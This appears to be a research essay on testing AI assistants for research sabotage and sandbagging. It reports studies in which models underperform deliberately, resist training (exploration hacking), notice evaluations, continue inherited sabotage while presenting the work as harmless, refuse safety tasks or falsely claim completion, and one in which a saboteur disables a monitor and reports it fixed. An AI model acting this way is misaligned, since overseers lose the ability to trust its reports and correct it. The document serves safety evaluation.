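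Rerunning the analysis can expose a misleading summary. In the lying experiment, a colleague could take the recorded answers of both copies and count the lies again, separately for each kind of question. This takes far less work than repeating the experiment, and it would reveal both a false total and the missing row. The colleague has to work from a plan that the team wrote before seeing the results, since otherwise they may compute only the figures that the assistant chose to report. They also need the records of every run, because if the assistant ran the comparison 20 times and saved only the best result, rerunning the analysis would confirm that result.

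A summary with correct figures can still mislead through its emphasis and recommendations. To check for this, the team can ask a second person or model to summarize the raw results without seeing the first summary. As with replication, another copy of the assistant is a poor choice for this task. If one summary opens with the increase in lies about the model's own actions and the other mentions it in the last line, readers know to discuss that difference. Honest summaries also differ, so the team needs to know how often two honest authors would disagree before it treats a difference as suspicious.

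| Check | False statement | Omitted finding | Distorted emphasis or slanted recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Exposes it if the reader finds the right run | Exposes it only if the reader looks beyond the report | Rarely helps |
| Rerun analysis | Exposes wrong figures | Exposes it if the plan includes the comparison and the records are complete | Helps only by supplying the full figures |
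| Independent summary | Exposes it if the second author reports the same result | Exposes it if the second author notices the finding | Most useful of the three, but honest authors also disagree |

A team can measure how much each check helps by adding it to the decision test. Suppose 40 of 100 readers choose wrongly after reading only a slanted report, and 20 of 100 do so when they also receive an independent summary. The summary reduces wrong decisions by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32. For raw logs, testers should also record how many readers open them. If only 10% do, the logs can prevent at most 10% of wrong decisions, assuming those readers are no easier to mislead than the rest.

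## Checking that the model is not underperforming in the tests themselves

All the capability tests described so far assume that the model tries to pass them. An assistant that wanted to sabotage its team's research would have good reason not to try, because a low score persuades the team to trust it.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant can reverse a result unnoticed. An assistant with this ability passes the test 90% of the time if it tries, and one without it always fails. If the assistant tries and fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 9%. But if a capable assistant would always fail on purpose, a failure leaves the chance at 50%. A harm inability argument has to hold even for an assistant that would fail on purpose.

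*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which deals with hacking skills, requires the developer to explain why a low score is sufficient evidence of inability. Balesni and colleagues state that every inability argument assumes the testers either elicited performance close to the model's ceiling or know how to estimate the ceiling from what they observed. They describe three arguments that a model did not sandbag: it is unable to, a monitor would have noticed, or the testers prevented it.

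### Arguing that the model cannot sandbag

A model can sandbag a test on its own initiative only if it realizes that the testers could interfere with its goals and that hiding its ability would help. Balesni and colleagues call this scheming reasoning. If a developer can show that a model is incapable of it, the model's low scores on other tests probably reflect its real ability.

Balesni and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't work for tests of the abilities that sandbagging requires. If the model fails a test of scheming reasoning, the team can trust the result only by assuming that the model wasn't sandbagging, and its only evidence for that is the failure itself. The claim that an assistant can't do deliberately weak research unnoticed has a similar problem, because holding back in research takes much the same skill as holding back in a test.

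The argument is also hard to make for recent models. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also got models to aim for specific scores, but had only mediocre success training one to reproduce a weaker model's answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which models with better reasoning and instruction-following were more likely to underperform when prompted to. If this pattern holds, the argument will get weaker as assistants become more useful.

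In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues gave models a reason to underperform on questions about hazardous biology and a strategy for doing so. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Because the models had a lot of help, the result shows little about what they would choose to do, but it is strong evidence that they can sandbag.

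Models may find it harder to underperform deliberately on coding tasks than on language tasks. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more on language tasks when testers had deliberately made them more aware of being evaluated. On coding tasks, the same models wrote in their chain of thought that they would underperform, then produced correct code. This would help a developer who tests for tampering with code, but Jang and colleagues trained a model to underperform on selected coding tasks, so the limit isn't general.

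### Monitoring the model during the test

A monitor has the best chance of noticing sandbagging when the model has to reason about it in writing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics research but learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than without that information and stated in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

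Balesni and colleagues accept monitoring as an answer if the model can reason about scheming only in text that is openly readable. They consider monitoring much harder to rely on if the model can disguise this reasoning in its text, and in 2024 they thought relying on it was impossible if the model could reason about scheming without writing anything down. The developer therefore needs a further inability claim, that the model can't hide its reasoning, and has to check that the model didn't sandbag the tests for that ability too.

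In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested what investigators can find when the chain of thought shows no sign of sandbagging. A red team at AISI prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless their input contained a particular trigger, and left the other three honest. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A blue team that didn't know which models were which then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity). In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

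To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues suspect the team exaggerated its probabilities somewhat to meet these thresholds.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
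| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident about deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging on more tests than any other model. Yew was a copy of a small honest model that the blue team already had for comparison, padded to look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and took Yew's ordinary mistakes to be deliberate. Investigators who overestimate a model's abilities will mistake honest failures for sandbagging.

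The probes pointed to Cedar across many tests, but they also reacted to the harmless habits of other models, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones.

Monitors were much better at detecting the models that Jang and colleagues trained to underperform. A monitor that saw only the final code and a short justification reliably distinguished them from weaker honest models. Jang's models reasoned explicitly about underperforming, while Taylor's did not, so a developer that relies on monitoring has to show which of these its own model would resemble.

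### Statistical signs and added noise

Testers can also look for sandbagging without reading the model's reasoning. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to check whether people are feigning an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, and 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

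When told to underperform, the small models in this experiment favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answer. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F about 58% of the time. Such a lopsided pattern might itself be a warning sign. But this sign and a score below the guessing rate both depend on multiple-choice questions, so neither can be used in a test of whether a model can reverse an experiment.

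Noise injection works on any test with a score, provided that the testers can alter the model. They add small random changes to its weights, the numbers that training has set, and run the test again. Noise should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability, so the score goes up. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, measure this with an improvement ratio:

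improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

If a model scores 20% without noise and at best 30% with noise, its ratio is 1.5. Across the models and benchmarks that Tice and colleagues tested, the ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging and 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time about models that were not in its training data.

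The method did much worse against Taylor's models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging on a given task.

The ratio is also biased because it uses the best of about 500 noisy runs. Suppose a sabotage test has 50 tasks and an honest model succeeds at five. By chance, it would succeed at ten or more in about 2.5% of runs, so among a hundred runs with noise too weak to affect it, at least one would probably double its score. Sabotage tests tend to have few tasks and low success rates, which makes this problem worse. Testers should rerun the test on new tasks with the noise setting that looked best to see whether the improvement remains. Hundreds of runs may also be too expensive when each one is a long research project.

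### Training the model on good examples

Testers can try to prevent sandbagging by training the model to do its best on the kind of task they are testing. The main proposal that Balesni and colleagues discuss is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which works as follows:

1. The testers collect tasks of one kind and randomly divide them into a training set and a test set.
2. They obtain an excellent solution to each training task from a person or from another model.
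3. They fine-tune the model until it reproduces these solutions.
4. They run it on the test set and compare its score with its score before training.

A model that has learned to solve the training tasks should find it very hard to deliberately fail the test tasks, because the two sets are indistinguishable.

The procedure depends on several assumptions. The demonstrations must be at least as good as what the model could do if it tried, since otherwise it learns to imitate worse work. If another sandbagging model produced them, the trained model would learn to underperform too. The demonstrations must also suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that is best at solving physics problems by simulation. If every demonstration derives the answer mathematically, training will steer the model towards its weaker method. Finally, the model must be unable to resist the training, for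 instance by influencing how its own weights change. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought such resistance might be far beyond the models of the time.

Researchers test the procedure on password-locked models, which perform well only when a password appears in the prompt and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. They measure the hidden ability with the password, then see how much of it they can recover without the password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.

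The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own hidden ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens early dangerous-capability tests in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from a previous version of Claude.

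As part of its 2024 sabotage evaluations, Anthropic also tested whether sandbagging could persist through safety training. It trained a model to sandbag in a dangerous-capability test, which reduced the model's performance to 36.1% of normal. Safety training that taught the model not to hide its abilities in such tests then raised its performance to 95.6% of normal.

In the auditing game, one demonstration per test raised Cedar's performance above the level its trigger unlocked, which is how the blue team caught it in phase two. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test it was sandbagging. They trained Oak on other tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking, and became less suspicious of it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues gave Oak one demonstration from the hacking test, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

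Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one subject often unlocked a model's abilities in others, but Oak shows that testers can't rely on this when a model sandbags selectively. General training against refusals, which had unlocked hidden abilities in some earlier studies, didn't improve any model in the game either. To rule out sandbagging in a test of research sabotage, testers need demonstrations of research sabotage.

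The same training sometimes improved honest models by about ten points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing possible sandbagging. This is usually enough to support a claim that a model is unable to do something, because that claim depends on the highest score the testers can get.

### Why long research tasks are harder

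Fine-tuning on demonstrations works best when the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks. Testers can easily arrange this for multiple-choice questions, but not for a research project that takes hundreds of steps. Each step in a demonstration follows from the demonstrator's earlier steps, while in the test the model has to continue from its own. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, only about 13% of runs would avoid such situations for 100 steps. A model that can recognize its own writing might also notice that it is no longer being trained on someone else's writing. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether advanced models could then go back to sandbagging.

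Good demonstrations of research are also scarce. Taylor and colleagues think it may be impossible to produce an ideal example of open-ended research, and they did not test such tasks. They add that another model's demonstrations could disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of thinking. Demonstrations of sabotage have to come from someone better at sabotage than the model might secretly be. People may still be good enough, judging by Redwood's small benchmark, but they won't be if models overtake them.

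Testers who can't produce good solutions but can recognize them may use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each task, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. This requires no demonstrations, but the model can learn only from what it attempts. In the method that Jang and colleagues used, training favors attempts that score above the average of several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score.

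Suppose a model makes eight attempts per task. If each has a 20% chance of success, about 83% of tasks will produce at least one success to learn from. If a sandbagging model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of tasks will. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this effect in 2024, when reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in some tasks but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model hardly ever produced a good solution.

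Jang and colleagues studied what they call exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids successful attempts during training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to underperform on coding problems that contained a sign of safety testing. It passed about 65% of test cases on problems without the sign and about 20% on problems with it. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a version weakly trained to underperform to two or three times its starting level. A strongly trained version stayed near 20% but still performed well on problems without the sign. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then restored its full performance in about 100 steps, even though the demonstrations were filtered solutions from a smaller model.

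If a model's score doesn't improve during reinforcement learning, that is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the test gives partial credit, because Jang and colleagues found that models had a harder time resisting training when different attempts could earn different scores. A team could apply this to sabotage tests by scoring each stage separately, for example finding the decisive experiment, changing its result and writing a consistent report.

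### How far results on deliberately locked models carry over

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes developer-induced sandbagging, which someone deliberately prompted or trained, from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from the model's learned goals or behavior. Nearly all the recovery and detection rates come from developer-induced sandbagging, while safety cases mainly concern the model-initiated kind.

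Monitoring is probably more effective than Taylor's tests suggest. The red team trained its models to follow a fixed rule about when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that sandbags for its own reasons may have to work out in each test whether and how to hold back, and a monitor could detect that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues consider their assumption that a model can skip this reasoning too cautious for the models of 2025.

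Training, by contrast, probably works better on a locked model than on one with goals of its own. The lock is a simple rule that fine-tuning can overwrite, whereas a model with its own goals might adapt to the attempt. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers had also trained the models to be good at the task they then hid, which may have made the ability easier to recover. To check whether depth of training matters, Greenblatt and colleagues built small models on an artificial task. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired it later. The number was still small, but an ability a model has hidden throughout its training may be harder to recover than the headline results suggest.

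Some experiments come closer to sandbagging that the model initiates itself. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, but let it find a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well. The model underperformed without being told to. Its improvement ratio under noise was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note said it would not be deployed if it did badly.

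*Propensities Please* (2026) applies the idea to research sabotage. It presents data-analysis questions as a test of whether a model could falsify research results, with a note that models that answer too many correctly will have this ability removed. Testers can ask the same questions with and without the note, which gives them the measure of true ability that they usually lack. However, the model also receives an instruction to underperform covertly, so the result shows how it acts on that instruction.

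Jang and colleagues looked for unprompted exploration hacking in leading models. It was rare when the prompt said only that the model was in training. When models found information about their training in files, a judge model classified about 18% to 23% of their responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. In many more responses, the model reasoned about the training without acting on it. A team therefore can't assume that a model will do its best just because nobody has asked it to hold back, particularly if it can read documents that explain what the test is for.

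### Reading a score before and after training

Suppose the team wants to know how often its assistant can identify the experiment that will settle a decision. In the earlier example of targeted tampering, the assistant could do this 20% of the time, which put its overall chance of success at 1.9%, just within the team's 2% limit. The team now fine-tunes the assistant on experts' analyses of past projects and tests it on 150 new projects.

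If the score rises from 20% to 22%, the overall chance rises in proportion, to about 2.1%, which is slightly over the limit. With 150 projects in each test, the 95% interval for the change is about −7 to 11 points, so the training may have had no effect. If the score rises from 20% to 65%, the interval is about 35 to 55 points and the overall chance becomes 6.2%, so the team can no longer claim that the assistant stays within the limit.

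| Change | Possible explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | The assistant was already near its ceiling | The same training unlocks a copy that the team has deliberately locked |
| 20% to 22% | The training was too weak | Better or more varied demonstrations raise the score further |
| 20% to 22% | The assistant resisted the training | A different method raises the score, or the assistant does better when nothing suggests a test |
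| 20% to 65% | The assistant had been sandbagging | A few demonstrations are enough, and comparable honest models gain little |
| 20% to 65% | The original prompts were poor | Ordinary changes to the prompt produce a similar rise |
| 20% to 65% | The training taught a new skill | The score rises gradually with more demonstrations, and honest models gain as much |

Without testing its training on a locked copy, a version of the model deliberately made to underperform, the team can't tell whether that training would have revealed a hidden ability. The copy has to be hard enough to unlock. In one of Jang's experiments, a model that had been told to underperform recovered within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while one trained to underperform kept underperforming for more than 500. A team that tested its method only on the easier case would overestimate how well it works.

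Even a large increase can overstate how much ability the assistant was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from a single demonstration but only 13 from the trigger that unlocked its hidden ability, so over half of the gain from the demonstration came from something else. If the same proportion applied here, only about 17 of the 45 points would come from hidden ability. Some gains don't reflect general ability. Taylor's models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves. The team should therefore test the assistant on projects that don't resemble the examples too closely.

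For the safety case, the team should normally use the 65% figure whatever the explanation, since an assistant that can learn the skill from a few examples might also learn it during use. The explanation still matters for the other tests. If the assistant was sandbagging here, the team can no longer treat its low scores on other tests as evidence of inability. If the prompts were poor, the team can improve them and repeat the tests.

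### Looking for plateaus across successive models

Testers can also compare a model with its predecessors. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general capability, which testers might measure by the computing power used in training. If scores on a dangerous-capability test normally rise with general capability, a model that falls below the trend deserves investigation. The intervals need to be small because a large jump could make a model good at sandbagging before anyone had developed elicitation methods to overcome it. After such a jump, testers would train and test models in between.

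Suppose four successive models succeed at a sabotage test 8%, 14%, 20% and 26% of the time. The trend predicts 32% for the fifth model, but it succeeds in only 20% of 150 runs. If its true rate were 32%, it would score 20% or less in only about one in 1,000 tests of that size. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the low score, but the prediction may be wrong.

Predictions of this kind assume that the ability improves smoothly, that the testers have the right formula for its growth, and that the models differ only in size and computing power. Even a smooth improvement in skill can produce an uneven trend in scores. If a task has three independent steps and the success rate on each rises from 30% to 50% to 70%, the success rate on the whole task rises from about 3% to 13% to 34%. Testers can reduce this problem by plotting the success rate on each step separately.

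The requirement that models differ only in size and computing power is harder to meet, because developers usually also change training data and methods between releases. A plateau check would flag Claude Opus 4.6 because it did worse than Opus 4.5 in SHADE-Arena without reasoning, but changes in training, more frequent refusals or flaws in the experiment could also cause such a drop.

The check also needs at least one early model that the testers have good reason to believe was trying. To investigate a suspicious plateau, they can fine-tune the new model and its predecessor on the same demonstrations. If the new model returns to the trend and its predecessor hardly improves, either the new model was sandbagging or the original prompts suited it badly. If neither improves, the plateau may be real, or the training may have failed on both.

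## Testing whether a capable model would sabotage research

Suppose a team tests its research assistant and finds that, after fine-tuning, it reverses the result unnoticed in 45 of 150 test experiments. The team can no longer claim that the assistant is incapable of sabotaging its research. It can add safeguards and make a control argument instead, or it can try to find out whether the assistant would ever use this ability.

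Evidence about willingness helps estimate a different factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula, the probability that the model schemes at all. If the assistant succeeds in 30% of its attempts, the team must show that it attempts sabotage in fewer than about 7% of experiments to establish that the risk for one experiment is below 2%. For the total risk across 20 experiments to be below 2%, the assistant must attempt sabotage in fewer than about 0.3% of them.

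None of this evidence supports an inability argument, which has to hold even if the model tries to sabotage research. It is also more fragile than evidence of inability, because a different prompt, more training or a better opportunity could change how often a skilled model attempts sabotage without the model learning anything new.

OpenAI's findings on its Astra models, released in September 2026, show how a developer comes to rely on a model being unwilling to sabotage research. OpenAI found that, when instructed to, the model could underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. It then pointed to its alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't establish how low Astra's violation rate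 is.

According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, finding out whether a model will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do. Testers running a capability test such as SHADE-Arena know what sabotage to look for because they assigned it, but in a propensity evaluation they have to recognize misconduct that nobody asked for.

### Simulated research inside an AI company

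Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in their simulation of a research assistant. They built the simulation on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, and copied the tools and working pattern of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Some scenarios gave the research a purpose that might provoke sabotage, such as changing a model's values or making it less likely to protect itself or report its users to the authorities. Others had routine purposes, such as improving a model's mathematics. In one activity, the assistant summarized experiments that compared differently trained versions of a model, a task similar to writing the half-page report in the lying experiment.

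An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People read a sample of the flagged runs and judged them all false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best. Souly and colleagues couldn't completely rule out that some of the flagged behavior was sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

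The result depends on the grader, which was hard to tune because there were no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on. Reviewing the flagged runs would not have revealed sabotage that the grader missed. Human readers may miss sabotage too. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors missed most of the sabotage an expert had put into safety experiments.

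Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused many of the safety tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, for example by arguing that some self-preservation is legitimate. They also objected to taking part in their own training, or to making changes with broad effects without human approval. The purpose of the research affected refusals the most. Whether the research concerned the tested model itself made no overall difference.

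When working alone, these two models often signaled that a task was complete without having attempted it. Sometimes they started work after two or three automated reminders. Souly and colleagues also met refusals in their own work, when Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception.

An open refusal is not research sabotage, because the team knows that the work hasn't been done. But a refused task provides no evidence of how honestly the model would have done it. This matters because the models refused mainly when they objected to the research, which is when a model would have the most reason to sabotage it.

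### Starting from someone else's sabotage

The gap had mostly closed by UK AISI's second study, announced in April 2026. Kirk and colleagues tested four models in 297 scenarios, this time running them inside Claude Code. The models were Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. Each had to carry out a whole task without human help. None sabotaged its task unprompted, and human reviewers again attributed the flagged runs to grader errors. Mythos Preview and the pre-release Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

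Kirk and colleagues also report that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. A model might leave a task unfinished because it lacks the ability, is quietly refusing or is deliberately doing weak work. A team can't distinguish these causes by counting sabotage attempts, so it would have to compare the unfinished safety tasks with unfinished tasks of other kinds.

The study also included a new test, a sabotage continuation evaluation, which works as follows:

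1. A separate model generates a realistic record of an agent sabotaging a piece of safety research, including its reasoning and actions.
2. The testers cut the record off at some point.
3. They give the tested model the record as the history of its own task and let it carry on.
4. They check whether it exposes and corrects the earlier problems or actively continues the sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
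|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | None found | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 Preview | None found | 0% | No cases to measure |

The last column gives the percentage of runs in which the model reasoned about sabotage in its chain of thought but presented its work to the user as harmless. It covers only runs in which the model continued the sabotage and the inherited history already contained reasoning about it, so the 65% applies to a small subset of all runs. In most of that subset, a colleague who read only the model's output would have been misled, though the chain of thought could have revealed the problem. Kirk and colleagues don't know why Mythos Preview differed so much from the other models.

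The 7% is how often Mythos Preview continued sabotage that another agent had begun, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would sabotage research in general. If another agent had begun to sabotage 1% of projects, and Mythos Preview took over all of them and behaved as it did in the test, it would continue the sabotage in 0.07% of all projects. The test is most relevant to teams in which one model takes over work from another. Those teams would also want to know how often the model reports the sabotage it inherits, since a model can stop the sabotage without telling anyone about it.

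It's less clear what continuing sabotage implies about starting it, and Kirk and colleagues leave the question open. A model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in some untested situation, but it may also just be imitating the text in front of it. The models rarely recognized that someone else had written the earlier steps, so the test did not usually fail for that reason.

### Overeager models

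Google DeepMind found more misbehavior in its own Gemini models, which misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs across 17 simulated settings (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026, *Gram*). Some settings would give a misaligned model a reason to protect itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help the model achieve a legitimate goal in a way the user had not intended.

The post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that the model running the simulation was normally told only to play out the setting and observe. When it was told to provoke misbehavior, the rate of misbehavior rose to as much as 8%. A propensity evaluation that strongly provokes the model will find more misbehavior, but some of it will be a response to the provocation.

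Lindner and colleagues attribute many of the cases to "overeagerness", which took two forms. Sometimes Gemini recognized a scenario as fiction and played the part of a misaligned AI because the story seemed to call for one. At other times it pursued its assigned goal so hard that it overrode limits the user had not stated.

To check such explanations, the researchers built an investigator agent that recreates a run in a fixed environment, confirms that the misbehavior recurs, and then changes one feature at a time to see which ones matter. In one setting, Gemini had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%. Across the study, making the settings more realistic and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero.

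An assistant inside an AI company may well come across a document about its own replacement, so the sabotage may not be mostly an artifact of the scenarios, and the lower figure may not apply to ordinary work. In a reply to comments on the *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* post, one of the researchers argued that a model whose behavior is too sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid all of them.

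This second view seems safer for a research team to plan around. A safety check is weaker even if the assistant weakened it only because it put too much weight on finishing its task. But the cause affects what the assistant is likely to do next. Sabotage that depends on the wording of a prompt probably won't form a long, consistent plan, so the team has a better chance of noticing it before it does serious damage.

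These results don't show that Gemini models are more inclined to sabotage research than Claude models. The two groups of testers used different scenarios and counted different things as misbehavior, and the DeepMind scenarios extended beyond safety research. A fair comparison would require running both families of models through the same scenarios with the same grader.

### An audit with known saboteurs

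When a propensity evaluation finds no misbehavior, the team needs to know whether it would have detected misbehavior if the model were prone to it. One way to check is to give the testers models deliberately trained to misbehave. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

The audit included three saboteur models and two benign models for comparison. The saboteurs started from a version of Sonnet 4.5 with internal knowledge of Anthropic and were trained on examples of a model undermining the company's work. The examples showed flagrant sabotage for one model and were meant to be subtle for the other two, but all three sometimes committed obvious sabotage. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur stopped the monitor from detecting misconduct and reported that the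 problem was fixed.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he classified all of them correctly. He estimated the chance that each model would try to sabotage the company at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

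The automated auditor found only the flagrant saboteur without help. It had usually scored the incriminating transcripts of the other two saboteurs correctly, but these were lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. Twenty damning transcripts among 2,100 are less than 1% and barely change an average, and the benign models also behaved erratically enough to raise their own averages. A team that runs its own propensity evaluation should therefore have someone read the transcripts with the worst scores, as Bowman did, because a model can have a low average even when some of its transcripts show clear sabotage.

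Five models are too few to show how reliable the audit is. An audit that catches all three saboteurs could have a true catch rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. If it also clears both benign models, it could still wrongly accuse benign models up to 78% of the time, at the same confidence level.

A more basic limit is that Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would be incriminating, and auditors might have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents make such comparisons effectively. The audit also didn't include a saboteur that behaves well whenever it recognizes an audit.

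The result is therefore useful evidence for a narrow claim, that Anthropic's audit with a person involved would probably detect a current Claude model that was sabotaging the company openly. But the most important threat for a safety case to address is a model that tries to hide its sabotage.

### How often a model knows that it is being tested

Both AISI studies tried to measure evaluation awareness, because a finding of no sabotage could be meaningless if the model knew it was being tested. The simplest measure is how often a model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. In the first study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

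These rates are hard to interpret. Souly and colleagues point out that a model may mention the possibility of a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its reasoning. Anthropic reports that two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, showed significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

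Testers can also ask models to tell evaluations from real use. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. To find out what made the tests recognisable, they ran ordinary tasks from their own institute's use of Claude Code through the simulator. The most successful model could tell these from the originals only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But models could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, and their reasoning often referred to how sensitive and high-stakes the situations were. In the second study, all four models could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

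If a task's high stakes make a model suspect a test, more realistic tools won't remove the suspicion. Much real research looks routine, so the same model might not be suspicious at work. An assistant comparing two small models might have no reason to suspect a test, even if the comparison will decide how the company trains its next model. The problem might not need solving if real safety research looks as dramatic as the test, because the model would then suspect a test at work too and behave the same way.

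In the discussion of the *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* post, one of the researchers said that results from asking a model which of two transcripts is a test should count as an upper bound on its awareness of being tested, possibly a loose one, because telling the model that one of them is a test helps it recognize the test. How often a model treats a scenario as a test without mentioning it remains unknown.

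A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can also distort results in either direction. Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognized an evaluation, but it sometimes misbehaved because it thought the scenario was a test of its ability to deceive and that it was supposed to pass. In the second AISI study, Opus 4.7 Preview never continued sabotage, but it also showed notably more unprompted evaluation awareness than the other three models. Its result may reflect either better behavior or greater suspicion that it was being tested.

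Testers could estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its conduct by comparing runs where it mentioned a test with runs where it didn't. But if the model never sabotages anything, the rate is zero in both groups, and they can't estimate the effect. Varying the realism of the scenarios would have the same problem if the model still did nothing wrong.

### What zero cases in 297 scenarios can rule out

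Leaving awareness aside for a moment, a clean result limits the rate of sabotage in the same way that 150 failures in a row limit the success rate in a capability test. If a model sabotages a proportion *p* of tasks, at random and independently, the chance that it sabotages none of *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

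(1 − *p*)^297 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/297) ≈ 1.0%

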